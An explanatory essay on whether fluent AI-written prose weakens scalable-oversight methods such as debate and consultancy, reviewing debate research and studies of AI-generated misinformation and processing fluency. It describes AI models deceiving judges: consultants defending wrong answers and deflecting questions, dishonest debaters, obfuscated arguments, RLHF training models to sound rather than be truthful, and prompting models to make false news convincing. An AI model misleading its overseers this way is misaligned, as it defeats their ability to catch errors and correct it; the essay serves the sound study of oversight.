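# Does fluent AI writing make falsehoods harder to catch in debate and other forms of AI oversight?

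## How an AI system's arguments are judged, and what it means to be misled

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model. In several proposed methods, a judge reads an AI system's argument for an answer and then decides whether the answer is right.

Much therefore depends on the writing. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce clear and confident prose on nearly any subject, whether or not the content is correct. If judges believe such prose more readily than it deserves, they will approve errors that read well. Experimenters can measure how often this happens, but they first have to decide what counts as misleading a judge. Fluent text (text that is easy to read and understand) might make a judge accept more claims of every kind,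 true and false, or it might make the judge worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference matters because a method that corrects for accepting too much may not help a judge who can no longer spot the errors.

### Why supervisors judge work they cannot check

Training an AI model usually requires somebody to judge its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, people rate or rank a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to earn better ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers what happens as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On still harder questions, people can't tell whether an answer is right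 even after reading its explanation, because any flaw is too subtle for them to notice.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters using RLHF cannot see the flaws in a model's answers, they will train it to sound truthful, which it can do without being truthful. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Such a system can mislead people without anything one would call a plan to deceive.

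The difficulty also arises outside training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts with an ordinary user who asks a chatbot for an argument they could not have produced themselves, such as a long derivation or an audit of a long schedule. The user cannot tell whether to accept the conclusion just by reading the argument.

### One story, two answers

Michael and colleagues built a small-scale version of the problem. They used science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters, each paired with a question that had one right and one wrong answer. The experts had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and some short quotations from it. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time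 got them right. General knowledge was little help because the stories were invented, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

To illustrate how the methods differ, suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back halfway to a colony. One answer is that fuel was running short, but the correct answer is that the captain had learned the colony no longer existed.

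In explanation-based oversight, the simplest arrangement, the judge asks one model for an answer and its reasons, reads the reasons, and accepts or rejects the answer. Suppose the model answers "fuel" and supplies two paragraphs about a warning light and a worried engineer. Every detail may be in the story, and the judge can check whether the reasons are consistent with each other, but can't see what they leave out. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, meaning that it need not accurately describe the process that produced the answer. An explanation is more helpful when the reader can test part of it. In their schedule example, a user who picks one of J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records will expose a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, regardless of how the model words its explanation.

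In consultancy, the judge can question a single model, and the experimenters tell the model which answer to defend. They assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred to the consultant would be right 50% of the time. A consultant assigned the fuel answer will quote the warning light and, when the judge asks about the colony, change the subject back to the engine room. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who knows the truth and sometimes argues against it. Real assistants should be right more than half the time, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. That is closer to everyday use, where someone has to decide whether to believe one chatbot's answer.

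Debate adds an opponent that argues for the opposite answer or, in some versions, criticises the first model's answer. Each model tries to win. The fuel debater quotes the warning light, and the opponent quotes a line from six pages later in which the engineer finds the tanks half full. In Michael and colleagues' version, a debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. One round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge gave a probability for each answer and lost a little of their score for every extra round, which discouraged them from extracting the whole story piece by piece. Judges of these debates were right more often than judges of consultancies.

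In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let each debater choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In these experiments, researchers assign the sides to see what happens when a debater does lie.

Hiding the story from the judge creates an information asymmetry, because the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. This is a convenient stand-in for a system that is cleverer than its judge, but Kenton and colleagues consider it artificial. A future system might reason better than its judge as well as know more, so they added mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge sees everything the debaters see. The distinction also matters for fluency, because a judge can trust a marked quotation however well or badly the debater writes, but has no such mark to rely on when it cannot follow an inference.

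### The bet behind debate

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false account consistent with everything the judge may come to see, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. They compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good, but can watch a second expert respond to it, and the two keep playing until the game is over and the novice only has to count the score.

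The analogy is based on a theorem in which the judge is not a human but an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose workload stays manageable as questions get longer). By checking a single expert's answers, this judge can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, it can solve everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists think is far larger. But the theorem assumes a judge that always applies its rule correctly and is unaffected by how an argument is worded.

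The paper's one experiment also involved no prose. Two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. Having opponents select the evidence therefore improved accuracy, but the experiment did not test the effect of rhetoric.

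Irving and colleagues call their claim empirical and list ways it could fail. The debaters need similar strength, because a much stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Training a model against a copy of itself solves this problem. Judges also have to follow an unnatural rule that a single exposed flaw should lose the debate, even when the same debater made another, more moving point. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will be tempted to keep believing the moving point. People also tend to grade an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. And some lies may be easy to tell but very hard to refute, as with an obfuscated argument, a long one whose fatal error neither the judge nor an honest opponent can locate.

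Whether debate works therefore depends in good part on human psychology. Irving and Askell made this their main point and called on social scientists to help test it. In their account, a judge who gives up biases when somebody points them out will reach better verdicts through debate than alone. A judge who enjoys having biases confirmed will reach worse ones, because confirming them becomes the winning strategy. This suggests that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, though they present the threshold as an intuition and add that nobody knows which side of it people are on.

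In their informal trials, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar may have trouble lying fluently at speed. Fluent detail from a person is therefore some evidence of honesty. There is no reason to expect a language model to have the same trouble, so a judge who also trusts fluent detail in machine-written arguments may be relying on a meaningless cue.

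More recent work also depends on the judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, outlines a safety argument for debate that lists "good human input" among its key assumptions, meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, on research at New York University and Anthropic, raises the possibility that people have blind spots, which are kinds of argument they keep misjudging no matter how often they are corrected. A bias toward well-written arguments would be a problem if it were one of these blind spots.

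### Credibility, persuasiveness and discernment

Studies of AI-written text measure several things that are easily confused. Credibility is how true or trustworthy readers rate a text, whether or not it is true. Persuasiveness is how far the text moves their beliefs or choices. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which reports AI debates on stories from the same collection, measures persuasiveness by how often the judge sides with a debater. Anyone can count this without knowing the right answer. A high score on either measure is not evidence of harm, since it is good if a well-written account of the captain's discovery convinces more judges than a clumsy one.

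Harm shows up only in a comparison between true claims and false ones, and for that psychologists have signal detection theory. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, explain it in terms of two rates. The hit rate is the share of true claims that a person accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that the person accepts. Discernment is how well the person separates true claims from false ones, and someone who lacks it will have many false alarms and will also reject many truths. Response bias is a general readiness to accept claims of both kinds. Someone with a strong bias towards acceptance has many false alarms too, but also many hits. The two people may believe exactly the same falsehoods for different reasons, and Hubeny and colleagues note that an intervention to improve discernment would probably do little for the person whose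 trouble is a low bar. (They add a further cause, a lower bar for claims that suit one's existing views.)

The standard measure of discernment is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, explains that plain accuracy mixes discernment with response bias.

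People judging news tend to err towards doubt rather than belief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin (1.12 standard deviations), and they were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (by 0.32 standard deviations). People distrust news in particular, and oversight judges may behave differently, but the result shows that response bias can run towards doubt as well as belief.

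A judge can also be accurate without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. The judge would score very well on many tasks, because current models usually pick correctly on them. The paper proposes measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge gives probability 0.8 to a truthful model's answer and 0.6 to a lying model's, the advantage of honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Like the two rates of signal detection, this measure separates the judge's response to true answers from its response to false ones.

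A debater can also mislead a judge who gives the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose ones that also convey something else. The debater with the correct answer about the colony could win using only passages that make the captain look like a coward. In their mathematical model, the extra information a debater conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict stays correct. However, experiments on debate and consultancy mostly score verdicts, which are much easier to score than the judge's impressions.

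### A worked example

In this invented example, a judge hears claims about stories, one at a time, and half the claims are true. The judge accepts 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. The judge is therefore correct on 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, or 70% overall.

Now suppose the model writes more fluently and nothing else changes. Assume this adds 0.5 to the log-odds of acceptance for every claim, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) and p is the chance of acceptance. For true claims, the log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.89, and acceptance rises from 80% to about 87%. For false claims, the log-odds rise from −0.41 to 0.09, and acceptance rises from 40% to about 52%. The judge is now right about 67% of the time.

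This change is entirely response bias, because the gap between true and false claims is 1.79 in log-odds both before and after it. (Measured as d′, the gap falls from 1.09 to 1.06, but only because the normal curve has a slightly different shape, so the fall can be ignored.) Accuracy fell only because this judge was already accepting too many claims. The same shift would raise the accuracy of a more sceptical judge, who accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, from 70% to 71%. The mix of claims matters as well. If 90% of them were true, fluency would raise the first judge's accuracy from 78% to 83%. That judge would still accept 52% of the false claims instead of 40%, and that rate matters most where one approved error does great damage. Zhang and colleagues therefore set separate limits on accepting false claims and on rejecting true ones.

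In a second case, fluent prose hides the holes in false arguments and does nothing for true ones. The judge still accepts 80% of the truths but now accepts 46% of the falsehoods. Accuracy is 67%, as before, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy could not tell the two cases apart. But in this case the gap has shrunk from 1.79 to 1.55. A judge who merely says yes too often can become stricter, and would be right 71% of the time with the best possible threshold. When the errors are hidden, the best threshold gives 68%.

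In a debate the judge cannot accept both answers, so what counts is the difference between the sides. Let the log-odds of choosing the honest side be 0.85, which again makes the judge right 70% of the time. (Khan and colleagues use a formula of the same form, the Elo rating from chess, to turn a gap in skill into a win rate. On that scale 0.5 in log-odds is about 87 points.) The effect of fluency now depends on who has it:

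| What fluency does in the debate | Log-odds for the honest side | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 70% |
| Adds 0.5 to both sides | 0.85 | 70% |
| Adds 0.5 to the dishonest side only | 0.35 | 59% |
| Adds 0.5 to the honest side only | 1.35 | 79% |
| Hides errors, both sides equally fluent | 0.50, say | 62% |

If fluent writing makes both debaters equally more persuasive, the effects cancel, which is the best reason to hope that debate is safe from fluent prose. A difference in style matters a good deal in any single debate, but if the honest side is the better writer half the time, the judge's average accuracy is 69%, almost as high as it would be without the difference. Accuracy suffers when the dishonest side is regularly the better writer.

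If fluent writing hides the flaw in the false argument, it lowers the 0.85, which stands for everything that lets the judge see which side is right. The 0.50 in the table is only an illustration of this drop. Making the honest debater equally fluent does not restore the number, because there is no bonus on the other side to cancel. The honest debater would have to find the error and get the judge to see it.

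A finding that readers rate fluent text as more credible leaves most of the question open. Readers may be accepting more claims of every kind, true or false, in which case a second, equally fluent debater should correct for this. The false side may tend to write better than the true side, in which case the remedy is to make both sides' writing equally good. Or fluency may make errors harder to notice, and neither remedy would help. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to report results for true and false claims separately and, in a debate, record how well each side wrote.

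## Whether readers find AI-written text more credible

Researchers who study AI-written text seldom report results for true and false claims separately. Journalists and other researchers often summarize this work as showing that readers find AI writing more credible than human writing. That can mean three things. Readers who don't know who wrote each text may rate AI texts above human ones. Readers may trust the same text more or less depending on who they think wrote it. Or AI texts may change more minds. Researchers test each of these with a different kind of experiment, and a text can do well on one measure and badly on another.

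Blind comparisons, which hide who wrote each text, come closest to answering the question about fluency because the author's identity can't sway readers. But a blind comparison tests whether readers can tell true items from false ones only if it includes both.

### True and false items, author hidden

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) ran the clearest test in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They collected real tweets on 11 subjects that attract false beliefs, such as vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. They then had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write others on the same subjects. Half of the 220 tweets were accurate and half were false. An online sample of 697 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, judged whether the tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them.

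The participants could not tell the authors apart. They took 63% of the human tweets to be human, and 63% of GPT-3's as well. Their judgments of truth did depend on the author:

| | Tweets by people | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets that readers accepted | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets that readers accepted | 8% | 11% |
| Correct judgments overall | 82% | 87% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.99 | 2.22 |

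(The last row is not in the paper. It applies the formula for d′ to the average scores.)

Later papers tend to cite this study for the second row, where acceptance of false tweets rose from 8% to 11%. That effect is real and is bad news for anyone fighting disinformation. But acceptance of true tweets rose four times as much, so readers were slightly better at separating truth from falsehood when GPT-3 wrote the tweets. They were too sceptical of the human tweets, rejecting 28% of the true ones, so becoming more accepting made their judgements more accurate overall.

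There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to oversight. First, the human and AI tweets made different statements, and GPT-3 may simply have chosen more familiar facts or stated them more plainly. Second, most people already have a view on whether the Earth is flat, but a judge who has never seen the story two debaters are arguing about has no such prior knowledge and must rely much more on the debaters' text.

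Spitale and colleagues also describe GPT-3's accurate tweets as easier to understand, but they did not test comprehension. Readers classified these tweets correctly more often than true tweets by people, and did so faster, in an average of 21 seconds rather than 29, although the tweets were of similar length. Either easier reading or more familiar content would explain these results.

The largest blind comparison points to a much smaller effect. For *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in mid-2025. Each participant read eight short news items about the war between Russia and Ukraine. People had written two true and two false items, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the other two true and two false ones. Participants rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale. They rated 47%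 of the AI items as mostly or completely real, against 44% of the human items, although the researchers had predicted that the AI items would seem less real.

In this study, readers in the countries that don't border Russia or Ukraine gave true items an average rating of 2.57 when people had written them and 2.64 when GPT-4o had. For false items, the averages were 2.14 and 2.19. Readers therefore rated the AI items slightly higher whether they were true or false, but they distinguished true from false about equally well, with a gap of 0.43 points for human items and 0.45 for AI items.

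However, the AI items differed from the human ones in more than their prose. GPT-4o elaborated on each headline and generated a new picture to go with it. Local experts then translated the items from English, so many participants read a translator's sentences, which may have reduced differences in style. I therefore think the near-zero result is good evidence about AI-generated news items but weaker evidence about fluent writing.

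A third study, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), scored true and false AI text separately. Its 504 participants judged news fragments, including some written by seven models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. They correctly judged 65.8% of the true AI fragments and 75.1% of the false ones. They leaned towards doubt, as people did in Pfänder and Altay's review of news judgments. *Interrupting the Chain* gives no matching figures for human-written fragments, so these results don't show whether AI authorship made any difference.

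Participants' accuracy at detecting fake news fell with practice, from 71.2% over the first ten fragments to 60.9% over the 21st to 30th. The researchers call this trend exploratory because they had not yet allowed for some people dropping out earlier than others. If it holds up, it would matter to anyone who plans to have human judges read arguments all day.

In a related experiment with 1,054 participants, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) again found that readers could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. This held for all six models tested, some of them small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

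### When every item is false

Many of the best-known comparisons contain only false claims. They can show whether people believe AI-written falsehoods more often, but not why.

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, came closest to isolating style, because they tried to keep the meaning fixed. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rewrite false news stories by human authors, then asked ten people recruited online to mark each story as factual or not. The raters caught 40.7% of the human originals and nearly the same share, 38.4%, of the versions ChatGPT had merely paraphrased. They caught only 24.2% when ChatGPT had been told to make the story more convincing, with the same content and a "serious, calm and informative" style. Nine of the ten raters did worse on these versions than on the originals.

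Asking the AI to be convincing therefore made a large difference, while AI authorship by itself made little. There were only ten raters, but the drop is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show how they would have judged true stories in the same calm style. They might have accepted more of those too, in which case they would be no worse at telling true stories from false ones.

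Chen and Shu also gave ChatGPT only the opening sentences of a false story and let it write the rest. Raters caught 21.4% of the results. When they asked ChatGPT for a piece of news without saying whether it should be true, it invented names, dates and figures, and raters caught 9.6%. I doubt that style has much to do with the 9.6% result, because readers can't tell that a date is wrong from the sentence alone, however badly it is written.

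Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, got the opposite result. They showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4. Participants judged the human statements accurate 49.6% of the time and GPT-4's 36.3% of the time. Their willingness to share was about 12% for both.

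Here the claims themselves differed. The human statements came from fact-checking sites and earlier research, so they were mostly rumours that had already spread far enough for someone to check them. GPT-4's came from a one-line request for an incorrect statement about COVID-19. One of them was that the virus only spreads in cold weather or in places with low humidity. It is not very surprising that rumours that had already spread did better than falsehoods written on request. The items were also about one sentence long, which left little room for good writing to make a difference. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that their results also differ from those of Spitale and colleagues because people's tweets may contain grammatical mistakes that give the false ones away, whereas news is usually free of them whoever writes it.

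In other comparisons, AI-written text did as well as human-written text or better. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises experiments by Kreps and colleagues in which readers found AI-generated news at least as credible as human-written articles. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in which 880 American adults read articles from a Russian propaganda site, published either before or after it started using AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the articles or how credible they found the site.

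*AI makes fake news more credible*, a statement from the University of Oslo, describes research by the linguist Silje Susanne Alvestad and her colleagues. The title's claim is based on reader ratings, not on the team's counts of persuasion techniques in propaganda. Americans who didn't know the source rated AI-generated disinformation as more credible and more informative than disinformation by people, and more of them wanted to keep reading the AI texts. The AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Alvestad.

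This is the right kind of evidence, but the university doesn't give the sample size, the effect size or the names of the models. It also doesn't say whether the researchers asked the models to be persuasive, which accounted for most of the difference in Chen and Shu's experiment. Because all the texts were disinformation, the ratings can't show how well readers tell true text from false.

In *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, a separate study within the same project, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues had five models, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, write more persuasive versions of 19 propaganda articles by people. The models used more emotionally loaded words and more appeals to authority, but a narrower range of persuasion techniques overall. The researchers did not test whether readers find the new versions more persuasive, which they leave to future work. A text can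 contain more persuasion techniques and still persuade fewer people, so these counts are not evidence that readers find AI-written text more credible.

### When readers know the author

A judge who oversees an AI system will normally know that an AI wrote the argument. People tend to rate text lower when they think a machine wrote it, so blind ratings may overstate how much such a judge would believe.

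*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes research predating large language models in which readers who didn't know the source rated computer-written news articles more credible than human-written ones. When researchers labeled the articles as written by a human or a computer, readers preferred those with the human label, even when the text was identical. The paper also cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not participants had already suspected it.

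Labelling headlines "AI-generated" seems to shift readers' response bias towards doubt, for true headlines as well as false ones. Stefkovics and Gere describe experiments by Longoni and colleagues and by Altay and Gilardi in which the label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or a person had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that the AI had done all the work.

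In one experiment, reported by the science and technology news site The Debrief, researchers showed more than 400 people social media posts about science and found that an AI label could make misinformation more credible while lowering trust in correct information. General doubt can't explain this, because it would lower trust in both. If the result is real, the label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. I wouldn't put much weight on it, though, because it is a single experiment and conflicts with the headline studies.

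In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the author. Labeling the message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. People can evidently be suspicious of a source and still be persuaded by its reasons, so telling judges that they are reading AI output is unlikely to protect them from a bad argument that is well made.

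Readers' distrust of AI text may also depend on the contrast with human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research on a "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI text when they believe that some of the texts they are reading are by AI and others are not. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge knows that both sides are machines, so any distrust should apply equally to both and might disappear altogether.

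### Whether AI text changes more minds

Persuasion experiments measure what people think or intend after reading, and the average difference between AI and human authors in these experiments is close to zero. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 7 studies with 17,422 participants, which yielded 12 estimates for models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Topics included vaccination, public policy and propaganda. Some studies used single messages and others live conversations.

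The pooled effect was g = 0.02 (p = .530), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.02 means that when one randomly chosen person reads an AI message and another reads a human message, the AI message has the larger effect about 50.6% of the time. At the top of the confidence interval, the figure is still only about 52.6%.

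Although the average was near zero, the estimates varied a good deal, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Neither the model, the subject nor the format made a significant difference on its own, but together they seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies, with conversations doing better than single messages. However, that analysis fits five coefficients to 12 data points, and it ranks GPT-3 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the analysis may be overfitted.

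Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, found a similar average across a much larger set of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI communicators were as persuasive as human ones overall, but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so the result combines the effect of a message's content with the effect of who seemed to be delivering it. Few of the experiments are likely to have involved a modern language model, because the paper appeared online in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

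Both meta-analyses measure how far people's views moved, and they count movement towards a true conclusion the same as movement towards a false one, so neither addresses discernment.

### Newer models and better prose

More recent work shows a clearer advantage for AI, at least in how good the writing seems. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for the same person, who could edit it until it reflected their view, though most left it unchanged. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing which the AI had written.

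On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer, 8.7 points more relevant and 23.4 points more informative, and thought their writers more confident and better educated. All three models shifted ratings in mostly the same directions. In further experiments with 8,798 readers, people also trusted the AI-assisted writers more. The results leave little doubt that many readers think better of a text and its author when an AI has helped, but the paragraphs expressed opinions, so there were no right answers to score.

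The weaker someone's own paragraph was, the more the AI improved the impression it made. I suspect differences in the human writing also explain some of the disagreement among the blind comparisons. Spitale and colleagues compared GPT-3 with ordinary Twitter users and found a 12-point advantage for GPT-3 on true tweets. Stefkovics and Gere took their true human items from established news outlets and found almost no advantage for AI.

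In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found a case in which a text became more credible as it lost details. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 trackable details. They gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, told it to pass the important parts on to the next AI agent, and repeated this for 100 steps, using a fresh copy of the model each time. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. The names and the cost tended to survive, while vote counts, survey percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear, mostly within the first 20 steps.

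The researchers ran similar chains with other kinds of text and had people read either an original or the version left after 100 relays. Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and more polished, but they found them less balanced and remembered fewer facts from them. A hundred relays is extreme, and the researchers again did not score true and false claims separately. Still, the details that disappeared are the ones a careful judge would want to check, and readers who never saw the original could not tell that they were gone.

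This evidence supports the common claim that AI-written text seems more credible, especially compared with ordinary people's writing, but not that readers generally believe it more. When readers weren't told who wrote the text, they accepted AI-written falsehoods from 13 percentage points less often than human-written ones (in Bashardoust and colleagues' study) to 31 points more often (for news that ChatGPT invented in Chen and Shu's study). The difference depended on the claims and on what the researchers had asked the model to do. The two experiments that compared AI and human authors on both true and false items found that readers were no worse at telling true from false when AI wrote the text, but these experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4o, which are far less capable than today's models.

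In a debate between AI systems, both sides' arguments are AI-written, so comparing two texts by the same model is more useful than comparing AI writing with human writing. Chen and Shu's experiment allows this comparison. Raters caught 38% of the false stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased and 24% of those it had written to be convincing. Both sides in a debate would be arguing to convince, which might offset this effect, but a judge who hears only one adviser would have no opposing argument to offset it.

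## Why easy, confident prose is believed

Chen and Shu's raters caught fewer false stories after ChatGPT rewrote them in a calm, serious style, even though the content was the same. Psychologists were studying effects like this long before chatbots existed. Their main explanation is based on processing fluency, which is how easy or hard a statement feels to read. People notice this feeling, seldom ask where it came from, and treat it as evidence about whether the statement is true.

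### Ease as a sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with almost no prose at all. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and asked whether each was true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students called the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. (They said "true" more often, which isn't the same as being right more often. The colour of the letters has no bearing on where Osorno is.)

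The effect was small, at d = 0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repetition has a larger effect, which a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put at d = 0.49. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate a mixture of those statements and new ones. They rate the repeated ones as truer. Researchers have found this in people aged 5 to 80, and with trivia, rumours, marketing claims and fake headlines. But repetition makes a statement familiar as well as easy to process, so ease may not account for the whole effect.

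Many other things make a message easy to process. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists readable handwriting, clear print, good sound quality and a familiar accent. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) adds common words and simple sentences, which matter most for AI-written arguments.

### When the cue works and when it stops working

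People have some reason to trust what reads easily. There are many ways to get a fact wrong and usually only one way to get it right, so people tend to meet the true version more often than any one false version, which makes it easier to process. People may also struggle to lie fluently, as Irving and Askell noted. The link between ease and truth is loose, though, and measurements of human-written misinformation conflict on whether it is easier or harder to read than the truth.

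In an invented example, 60% of the true statements a reader meets feel easy to read, and so do 40% of the false ones. If half of all statements are true, an easy one has a 60% chance of being true and a hard one has a 40% chance, so the reader should add about 0.4 to the log-odds of an easy statement and subtract 0.4 from those of a hard one. Now suppose a language model writes all the statements, and they all feel easy. Ease no longer helps the reader tell true statements from false ones, but a reader with the old habit still adds 0.4 to the log-odds of every statement, true or false.

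That looks like pure response bias, but readers also lose a clue to which statements are true. In ordinary human writing, fluency favoured true statements slightly more often, which widened the average gap between true and false ones by about 0.16 in log-odds. Smooth writing can therefore reduce discernment compared with ordinary human writing, even if it favours no particular falsehood. In a debate between two equally fluent models, the extra 0.4 would cancel out, but readers would still lack the clue.

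People can learn to associate ease with falsehood rather than truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, taught participants to do this and found the usual association harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. A judge of AI arguments needs to learn instead to give ease no weight in either direction.

### Readability

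Most of the experiments above used single sentences. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews research on longer science texts, which has found a similar pattern called the "easiness effect". Non-experts rate more comprehensible texts as more credible. After reading such texts, they also feel more able to judge for themselves whether a claim is right and, in most of the studies, less inclined to consult an expert. The last result is worrying for oversight because a judge who feels no need to check a claim will miss errors that only checking would reveal.

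*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measured how much readability explains confidence in AI text. The researchers gave 297 people with a background in computer science abstracts of published papers to edit for an imaginary conference. Some received the original abstract and others a version by GPT-4o, and half of the participants didn't know which kind they had. These participants rated the AI abstracts more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), changed about 63 fewer characters, and were 2.34 points more confident about the result. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the difference in confidence fell to 1.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

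Readability therefore accounts for nearly half of the extra confidence. Each extra point of readability went with 0.22 points of confidence, so a five-point gap in readability gives about 1.1 points, which is the size of the drop. But participants supplied both ratings, and someone who likes an abstract for other reasons may also rate it as more readable. "Confidence" here meant expecting reviewers to accept the abstract, not believing that its claims were true. The reviewers, who compared each edited abstract with the published original, accepted 71% of those that began as AI text and 73% of those that began as human text, so the extra confidence was not matched by a higher acceptance rate.

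Participants generally edited AI text less than human text, but those with doctorates edited it more, possibly because experience had taught them to distrust such smooth prose.

### Whether harder text makes readers more careful

If easy text makes people less careful, difficult text might make them more careful, and two well-known experiments seemed to confirm this. Alter and colleagues (2007) gave people puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer, and those who read them in a hard-to-read font seemed to reason more carefully. Song and Schwarz (2008) asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. When the font was hard to read, participants were more likely to notice that the ark was Noah's.

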